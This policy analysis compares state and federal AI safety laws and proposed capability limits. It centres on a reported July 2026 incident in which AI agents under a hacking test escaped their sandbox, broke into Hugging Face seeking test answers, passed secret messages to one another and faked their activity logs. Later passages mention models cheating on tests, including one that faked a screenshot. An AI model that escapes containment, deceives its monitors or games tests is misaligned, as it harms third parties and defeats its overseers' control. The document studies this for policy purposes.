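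The FRONTIER Act would keep the 10^26 threshold but classify the largest developers mainly by their AI spending. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a "large" developer would need more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI-related development spending over three years, counting its affiliates. A "very large" one would need more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. This handles some cases better than the state laws do. For example, a household goods company with $80 billion in revenue and one small AI laboratory is a large frontier developer in California, but would not be one under the federal bill unless its group had spent $1 billion on AI.

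The bill would let a new official in the Commerce Department raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Raising them would help a regulator worried about covering hundreds of models, but the official would need to lower the compute threshold if better training methods let a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations do what used to take 10^26.

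In return for these federal duties, which include yearly audits for large developers, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte gives the usual reason, which is to prevent a patchwork of state rules. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law this provision targets, but the word "new" leaves room to argue that existing state duties would survive. The provision would certainly stop a state from later expanding those duties with something like New York's distillation clause.

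States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI systems. They would therefore keep most laws triggered by how AI is used, while the federal government took over the duties that depend on a model's capability. The bill would threaten SB 53 more than Colorado's rules for landlords and employers, which is roughly the reverse of the administration's priorities in court.

The bill may change before it advances. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but leave more protective ones in force. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

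Deciding which law is more protective could be difficult. SB 53 requires a company that has $600 million in revenue and has spent $300 million on AI to publish and follow a safety framework. The July version of the federal bill would not, because the company's spending is too low. For a company that has spent $2 billion, the federal bill would be stricter, because it requires an audit and SB 53 does not. If courts compared the laws one duty at a time, the first company would still have to follow its Californian framework and the second would have to undergo a federal audit. If they compared each law as a whole, the first company could be freed from the framework requirement because of an audit requirement that doesn't apply to it.

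## The Hugging Face incident: a covered company with nothing it had to report

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that work towards a goal on their own by running programs and using other computer systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time.

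### The break-in

OpenAI wanted to measure how good its models were at hacking. It switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems and confined them to a test environment with no access to the open internet. The models escaped and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Without being told to, they broke into its systems to look for the answers.

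The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the attack and stopped it without OpenAI's help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It announced the breach on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and a more capable unreleased model.

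In August, Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, described the findings of METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that had investigated with OpenAI's permission. Agents had been leaving each other secret messages on a message board inside OpenAI's systems. About 1,200 agents found the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Some agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity as early as May, but it let the investigators examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

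Nobody was injured, and the financial damage seems to have been limited. Other companies have had similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed its past hacking tests and found three occasions on which its Claude models had got into outside organisations' systems, and Meta disclosed one incident.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines four kinds of incident.

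| What happens | What else the law requires | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them | Death or bodily injury | No injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property loss | Far below both figures |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No injury |
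| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring | It happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

The incident came closer to the second kind than the table shows. The conduct listed in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. OpenAI's models did both, and the incident fell short only because the damage was too small. The law counts intangible property, so stolen data could have added to the total, but the loss would still have had to exceed $1 billion.

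The third kind, loss of control, is reportable only if someone is hurt, so it does not cover what happened, even though most people would call that a loss of control. A model could operate uncontrolled on the internet for months and destroy $900 million worth of data without meeting the definition of either the second or the third kind.

The only remaining kind is the fourth, deception. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an Institute for Law & AI analysis, Arnold and Llerena (2026) split it into three conditions and found each uncertain.

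The first is whether the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and one could say that they had just used every available means to solve the task. Passing a test with stolen answers misleads the developer about a model's ability, but a test is not obviously a control or monitoring. The faked logs that METR and Redwood later found make this condition much easier to meet, because developers use activity logs to monitor their agents.

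The second condition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. The exclusion makes sense when researchers deliberately tempt a model to lie, since a lie is then the expected result. KQED read it too broadly when it wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking skill on a set task, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, nobody had designed it to elicit deception or an attack on a real company. They considered the second condition arguably met.

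The third condition, that the event demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model increase the possible consequences of its actions, and that limited financial harm to one company falls far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. OpenAI could add that, according to Hugging Face, most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques, though much more slowly.

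The law also gives no baseline for the increase in risk. Suppose a developer believed there was a one in 10,000 chance each year that one of its models would do $1 billion of damage unsupervised, and after an escape it revised that to one in 1,000. The risk has grown tenfold, which sounds material, but the expected loss has gone from $100,000 to $1 million a year, which a company of OpenAI's size would hardly notice. SB 53 would let the developer's lawyers make the first judgement about which comparison matters, before the state knows anything has happened. Arnold and Llerena object to this order because the state wants the report to find out whether the risk has increased.

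### The hearing on 10 August

At a hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told two state Assembly committees that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena had called the question unclear. Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their report, and the faked logs would have been a good reason to look at the fourth kind of incident again.

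The California Assembly's background paper for the hearing described SB 53's reporting duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It left out deception, the only kind of reportable incident that could have applied here. It also described the law as covering only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, although smaller frontier developers must report incidents too. The legislature's own staff overlooked these points, so smaller developers may well do the same.

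Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". One reason is that when a company reports nothing, the state cannot easily tell whether it had no critical safety incidents or decided that none of its incidents qualified.

The public would not have learned much from a required report either. A report needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. State law exempts these reports from public records requests, and the office's yearly summary, which begins in January 2027, will be anonymised. SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the victim. If OpenAI had filed a report and otherwise stayed silent, Hugging Face might never have learned who attacked it.

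Members of the public can also file reports through the portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Hugging Face could therefore have used it in July, but it would not have known which developer to name, and the office is not required to review reports from the public.

### Coverage and reporting

SB 53 covered OpenAI. The company's revenue is far above $500 million. It does not publish how much compute its models take, but both OpenAI and state officials have discussed the incident as one the law could reach. The unreleased model could count too, because the law defines a frontier model by its training, whether or not it has been released. The reporting form's question about internal use suggests that the drafters expected incidents before release.

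The failure was in the incident rule. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, or dropping the revenue test, would have covered more companies without making this event reportable. SB 53's yearly review does not address this problem, because it covers only the definitions of the models and developers that fall under the law. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", which is true of the coverage rule but not of the list of reportable incidents.

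SB 53 still requires OpenAI, as a large frontier developer, to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that OpenAI chooses. A summary covering July could reveal a good deal if OpenAI assessed the risk and treats testing as internal use, a term the law doesn't define. Arnold and Llerena note that a company required to report only the assessments it makes has a reason to make fewer, and that some state laws restrict who in government may see the results.

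OpenAI must also follow its own safety framework. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack. If he finds that OpenAI broke its framework, he can seek a fine, even though the company had no incident to report.

### The same facts under SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general within 72 hours. In the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), this meant an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm occurring" by any of four means:

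- a covered model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request
- theft, misuse, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- the critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a model to cause or materially enable critical harm

The first and third items fit what happened. OpenAI might have argued that the behaviour was partly at a user's request because its researchers had asked the models to hack, but they had asked for hacking inside the test, and nobody had asked for an attack on Hugging Face. The third item avoids that argument because the closed test environment was a technical control and it failed.

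SB 1047's condition about critical harm resembles the one that makes SB 53's fourth kind of incident so hard to meet, but it is easier to satisfy. SB 1047 did not require deception or exclude evaluations. The increase in risk had to be demonstrable, not material, and the damage threshold was $500 million, while SB 53's is above $1 billion. For four days in July, models that were good at hacking were loose on the internet with their safety filters off. The chance of a very costly attack was surely higher than if they had stayed in the test environment. But OpenAI could have replied that agents looking for test answers were never likely to cause mass casualties or half a billion dollars of damage.

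A court would probably have found the event reportable under SB 1047 if the models had met the bill's compute and dollar tests. The bill would have given a developer 72 hours to report, starting when it knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. OpenAI knew enough by 21 July at the latest, so its report would have been due no later than 24 July. If the event had counted under SB 53, that law's 15-day deadline, measured from 21 July, would have fallen on 5 August.

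Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He is right about reporting, but the bill is much less certain to have prevented the break-in. It required developers to assess a model and put safeguards in place before using or releasing it, but exempted use for training or "reasonable evaluation", and this was an evaluation. Bonta could have argued that the hacking test was not a reasonable evaluation because the models could leave the test environment.

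The duties that applied before training had no such exception. One required cybersecurity protections, but mainly against outsiders gaining access to a model or misusing it, and here the model got out. Another required a developer to be able to shut its models down promptly. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agents at any moment, but it would first have had to notice what they were doing. The general duty to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of critical harm fits best, but Bonta would have had to prove that the test created such a risk, which is harder than showing that it went wrong.

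Audits might have made more difference. SB 1047 would have required them from January 2026, and an auditor at OpenAI that spring could have asked about the irregular activity in May. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that mandatory audits and further obligations could have helped prevent incidents like this. A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have brought state policy forward by about two years, which is also how much earlier its audits would have started than those Illinois will require from 2028. But the auditor would have checked compliance with OpenAI's protocol, and nobody knows whether that protocol would have covered a test like this one.

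Wiener also had an interest in the answer, since he was running for Congress when he made the claim. In July he had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 a strong law. Two of the eight members of Congress who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret doing so. Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the incident.

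### New York, Illinois and a use trigger

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would not have required a report even if they had been in force. Arnold and Llerena found that both define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so New York's 72-hour deadline would not have applied. The RAISE Act as first passed might have covered the event, because it counted control failures and unrequested behaviour much as SB 1047 did.

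A law triggered by deployment, the kind Newsom's veto message seemed to favour, would not have covered the incident. The agents were running inside their developer's own tests, which both of Colorado's AI laws mostly exclude, and one of the models had no outside users. Public use of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have revealed anything either, because OpenAI had removed the customer version's filters for the tests.

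### The case for a narrow rule

The Office of Emergency Services defended SB 53's definition. Its spokesperson said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", and there are good reasons for that limit.

One is volume. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app faked a screenshot of the finished app instead. If every unrequested action had to be reported, large developers might file thousands of reports a year, and SB 53 requires the office to review each one. Reviewers could easily miss a serious report among so many minor ones.

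A broad rule could also discourage testing. Anthropic found its three incidents by checking its old tests. A competitor that had not checked would have had nothing to report and would have looked safer. Writing reports during an emergency also takes staff away from containing it, and the reports may describe unfixed security flaws.

But these are mostly reasons to make reports short, confidential and sometimes slow. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law can cover a wide range of events if each report takes little work, and can require more burdensome disclosures only for narrow categories. They would let a company send a brief notice while it is dealing with the problem and a full account later. Companies could report less urgent events periodically, and in anonymised, combined form where that would avoid punishing those that look hardest for problems.

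SB 53's definition is also oddly narrow, because three of its four kinds of incident require serious harm to have happened already. The state would usually hear about a mass-casualty event without the developer's help. The legislature seems to have wanted broader reporting. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the purpose of incident reporting as tracking "severe or high-risk events". SB 53's findings call for timely reports in case advanced abilities emerge that "may pose a threat to the public". The Hugging Face incident was a warning of that kind of threat.

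### OpenAI's proposed amendments

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. On 21 August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen the law, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to do so. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure 18 days earlier.

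OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Its proposal would require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. According to The Next Web, OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential data.

A monitoring duty is a useful addition to a reporting duty because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests only after Hugging Face had stopped it. But the proposed definition closely follows the July incident. The table applies it and the two statutory definitions to five events, two of which come from the news. KQED reported that another unreleased OpenAI model left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a website where programmers share code.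 In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government site after a practice version of the site failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes that episode.

| Event | SB 53 | SB 1047 | OpenAI's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models under test break into Hugging Face | Doubtful, and the state said no | Probably | Yes |
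| A model leaves its test environment and posts to GitHub | Unlikely | Arguable | Unlikely |
| A model files visa applications on a live government site | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| A thief copies a frontier model's weights, and nobody has been hurt so far | No | Probably | No |
| A model fakes a screenshot to pass a test | Unlikely | No | No |

OpenAI's wording adds break-ins at other companies to what the state can learn about, but probably not the escapes from test environments that come before them. An escape that harms no one would warn a regulator before any damage is done. The definition also leaves out stolen weights, which Arnold and Llerena would make reportable even if no harm followed. They would also include loss of control and events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that show a failure of safety or security.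 These terms are less precise than OpenAI's, so they recommend giving an agency limited power to refine them by rule.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports another objection from Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura accepted that monitoring and security requirements may be necessary, but argued that they would cost smaller developers more than they would cost OpenAI and could protect OpenAI from competition. OpenAI had told Newsom a year earlier that young companies often cannot absorb such costs. The legislature could address this by placing the monitoring duty only on large frontier developers, as SB 53 already does with safety frameworks.

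The amendments had little chance of passing quickly, because OpenAI proposed them in the final days of the legislative session.

### What should follow a report

A wider definition would not settle what the state does once a report arrives. Mission Local notes that members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records with little success, and that the outside investigators could look only where OpenAI allowed. Arnold and Llerena list what a regulator would want to know: how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, how long OpenAI took to detect and stop the attack, whether it had seen earlier signs, and when it planned to restart the tests. SB 53 requires only a short statement, which need not include any of this, so they want agencies to have investigative powers. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche 2026) similarly criticizes state laws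 for requiring reports without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. If developers have no duty to keep logs, the most useful records could be gone by the time anyone investigates.

After Anthropic's October disclosure, Hoefer writes, a new White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the disclosure process. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would also limit what states can require, sets a 72-hour deadline and defines an incident by four separate triggers, three of which require no harm. Under a rule like that, the lack of injuries in July would not by itself have ruled out a duty to report.

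SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but a company that preferred California's narrower definition could keep using it when reporting to the state.

### Executive Order N-9-26

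Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September 2026. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described it as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, the order told state agencies to speed up two new laws on AI auditing and to recommend further measures by 16 November, on subjects including mandatory independent verification, auditors working inside AI companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. Neither auditing law requires any developer to be audited.

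Newsom named four outside experts on 23 September: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The state published the recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California, they include expanded incident reporting as well as the state-set baseline standards and independent testing. Under the recommendations, companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

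The new proposal would let the state order a shutdown itself, whereas under SB 1047 the attorney general would have had to ask a court for the order. That power depends heavily on the incident-reporting rule, because officials cannot order a shutdown if they do not know a model has escaped. The July attack lasted four days. Even if SB 53 had covered it and OpenAI had discovered it on the first day, a report sent at the 15-day limit would have arrived on 24 July, 11 days after the attack ended. Under a 72-hour limit, the report would have arrived on 12 July, a day before the attack ended. An emergency power needs something closer to SB 53's existing 24-hour rule, which applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

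The Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote, published eight days before the recommendations, lists the sorting of incident reports among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk. The state would need to sort those reports within hours to use a shutdown power.

An executive order cannot amend SB 53, so a broader incident rule needs a new statute. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, and the next governor, Xavier Becerra, will have to decide whether to take up the recommendations. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless they pass with an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote. Without that clause, a rule passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, after New York and Illinois had used California's current definition for a year.

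## Proposals to trigger on measured capability

Between September and early December 2026, members of Congress, two California officials and the leaders of OpenAI each proposed limits on AI development that do not depend on 10^26 operations. SB 53 contains a standard for judging them. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act, the Department of Technology must weigh three practical matters when it recommends new definitions:

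- whether a developer can tell, before it starts to train or deploy a model, that the definition will cover it
- how complicated it is to work that out
- whether anyone besides the developer can verify the answer

The act adds the words "if possible" to early knowledge and simplicity, but not to outside verification. None of these criteria concerns how dangerous a model is, so a threshold could meet all of them and still cover the wrong models, which is the usual complaint about thresholds based on training compute.

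### California's "speed limits" bill

State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Bonta announced their bill in early December, and Becker introduced it on 7 December, when the new session opened. Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* uses the word "pacing", which means slowing the most advanced AI work so that safety measures can keep up.

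Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which targets recursive self-improvement. Leading developers would report every month how much computing power they spend on safety and how much on advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. The bill would cap the share of computing power a company could devote to self-improvement and require a waiting period before the company used a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust the cap and the waiting period every quarter.

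The limits apply to how a company divides its computing power and what it does with its own models, so the trigger is neither training compute nor measured capability. The waiting period resembles a use trigger because a company could not yet use a new model to develop its successor, regardless of how else it used the model. A company whose model could help design a pathogen would not breach either limit unless it used the model for self-improvement.

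Becker said the bill would cover the five labs moving fastest, but did not name them. Ranking labs by speed could leave out a leader that has slowed down and include a company that is far behind but catching up quickly. A developer also cannot know its own rank without knowing how fast its competitors are moving, which they mostly keep secret.

A cap on the share of computing power used for self-improvement also limits the speed of that work only loosely. Suppose the cap is 10% and a company's computing power grows to 2.6 times its size in a year, in line with the world's stock of AI chips. The company could do 2.6 times as much self-improvement work without exceeding the cap. To hold the absolute amount steady, the office would have to cut the cap by about a fifth every quarter, ending the year at 3.8%. Quarterly reviews make that possible, which is an advantage over SB 53, where a new threshold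 needs a new statute.

The harder question is which work counts. A model that fixes a bug in the training code at an engineer's request has helped to build its successor, and so has a team of agents that designs the whole training run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the agents doing it, and how the company allocates its computing power. The bill's definitions would probably need something similar. Becker said the cost of independent evaluation was still being worked out.

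Other lawmakers prefer a moratorium to a cap. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a legislative package, also introduced on 7 December, that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A moratorium avoids arguments about percentages but depends even more on how self-improving AI is defined, since any work that meets the definition would be illegal.

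### A federal ban on "precursor" traits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Because it would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, it is a capability trigger in the strict sense. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI systems people already use.

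That objection points to a general difficulty with lists of traits, which is that abilities come in degrees. Suppose a statute banned any system "able to improve AI systems". Anthropic writes that AI has already begun to automate more of the work of building AI, so a court reading those words literally would find the trait in products on sale today. The legislature could avoid this by banning only a high level of the ability, but it would then need a test, a cutoff score and someone to run the test. Reason's complaint is strongest against a trait with no specified level.

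The sponsors might not mind, because they want to pause advanced development anyway. If the ban covered only systems far beyond today's, the pause would be the only effective restriction. But criminal law needs more precision than most law, because American courts can strike down an offence so vague that people cannot tell what it forbids.

A developer could also break a ban on a trait before it could know that its model had the trait. Developers can test unfinished versions during training and stop when a trait begins to appear, but to stop early enough they would have to stop at a warning sign, which the law would also have to define.

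A shorter list would reduce the difficulty but not remove it. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes a similar plan from Representative Khanna, the Human Control Over AI Act, as a ban on self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. Either bill would raise the same question as Becker's about a model that fixes a bug in training code.

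### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, came out on 30 November. It proposes that AI companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and that they pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

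Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the model reads a passage one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose that for four tokens in a row it gave the correct one probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. Multiplied together, these make 0.04. Perplexity is the inverse of their geometric average:

(1 ÷ 0.04)^(1/4) = 25^(1/4) ≈ 2.24.

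The model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.24 equally likely options each time. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of the score, here about 0.80, and call it the log-perplexity or the loss.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), eight days before Altman and Brockman's post, and published the company's own scores. The scores in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), converted on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

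| Stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% |

Unlike the triggers in the state laws, perplexity reflects improvements in training methods. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computation, the compute count halves but the perplexity stays the same. A fixed perplexity limit would therefore not go out of date as the limit of 10^26 operations does, and it would do much of what SB 1047's discarded performance test was meant to do. A commentator from METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), doubted that perplexity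 was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute for this reason.

It also does not require guessing which abilities will matter. Pachocki does not know what will emerge between 0.68 and 0.70, and he warns that "we may not be testing for them today". A test for weapons knowledge cannot detect a danger nobody has thought of, but a general measure at least indicates that the model is outside the range people understand.

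What happens at a limit is much vaguer. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal that companies commit not to cross a limit until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Neither he nor Altman and Brockman chose a number for the first limit. Constantin notes that the 30 November post also leaves out who would check compliance and what would happen to companies that broke the rules. The educational technologist Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, read it as a fancy way of having no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September to its competitive disadvantage, but it did so voluntarily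 and not because a rule required it.

### Kaplan's reply for Anthropic

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

First, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, reproduces Kaplan's comparison of loss with Anthropic's internal capability index, on which higher scores are better.

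| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but score 15.5 points apart. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but it scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140, so a limit on loss would have treated them alike.

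Pachocki could answer that reinforcement learning mostly draws out intelligence already acquired in pretraining, and that he proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". This reply has some force, since low perplexity may show how much there is to draw out. But if a limit exists to keep people safe, what the finished model can do matters more than its potential. On this point SB 53's crude compute count is better than perplexity, because it includes the compute used for reinforcement learning. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws built on pretraining scale might fail as companies found other ways to improve their models, and a perplexity limit has the same weakness.

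Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can change the score by changing the mix of training data or the format of the evaluation. Under a cap, a company would want its model to score badly. Suppose the model has a loss of 0.60 on code and 1.00 on prose. A test with equal parts of each gives 0.80. If the company tests on 30% code and 70% prose, the same model scores 0.88 and looks like a model from several years earlier.

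Even honest companies cannot currently compare scores, because each measures its loss on its own private code. Kaplan says only the slopes of the curves can be compared. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. For example, suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. A model that splits the passage into 125 tokens has a loss of 0.80 per token, while one that splits it into 160 has a loss of 0.625, which is past the range that worries Pachocki. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this discrepancy. A common test text would solve the problem of private code, although someone would have to keep it out of every company's training data.

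The third objection is that companies that agree to limit only pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan warned that this "may be a more dangerous path", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat its grader, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face to look for test answers may be an example. Kaplan would track a combination of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This combination describes the danger better, but companies would find it harder to agree on three disputed measures than on one.

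### How the proposals meet SB 53's criteria

| Proposal | Knowable before training | Simple | Checkable by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations (current law) | Yes | Yes | Partly, through cloud providers' records |
| California's cap on self-improvement | A company's own spending, yes; its rank among the five, no | No | Yes, if evaluators can see internal records |
| Federal ban on precursor traits | No | Easy to state, hard to apply | Only by testing the model |
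| Limit on perplexity | Roughly | One number, but no common scale | Not while each company uses its own code |

The monthly check by independent evaluators in California's bill would be stronger verification than anything in SB 53, but it would be complicated because the evaluators would have to classify thousands of research tasks as self-improvement or something else. The federal ban would not provide early warning.

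Outsiders could not check a perplexity threshold, at least in the form OpenAI has proposed. But developers could estimate early whether a model would cross it, because scaling laws let them forecast loss from smaller training runs. The forecast would be less certain than a compute total, and a developer whose model came out slightly better than expected could cross the threshold by accident.

### What an outside test would need

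A more direct trigger would be a test, run by someone other than the developer, of whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Several legislatures were considering such tests in December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require approval before any release. Unlike the July version of the FRONTIER Act, none of the three would override stronger state laws.

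The Massachusetts Senate has passed a requirement for independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The requirement is part of an economic development bill, but the House version does not include it. The two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree.

Any such test would depend first on access. Testers need the model with its safety filters off, and they need to be able to fine-tune it and give it tools and a large inference budget, since a weak attempt to bring out an ability is poor evidence of whether the model has it. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. That is much more access than METR and Redwood had at OpenAI, but it is voluntary, and a law would have to guarantee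 it at less willing companies.

A capability test needs a pass mark fixed in advance and a large enough sample. Suppose 4 of 20 novices complete a laboratory procedure using a search engine, and 8 of another 20 complete it with the model's help. Even if the model made no difference and everyone had a 20% chance of success, the second group would have at least 4 more successes about one time in twelve. With 100 people in each group, a gap between 20% and 40% would arise by luck less than once in a thousand trials. Recruiting 200 people for every new model is slow and expensive, so a regulator would probably use quick automated tests first and reserve human trials for models that do well on them.

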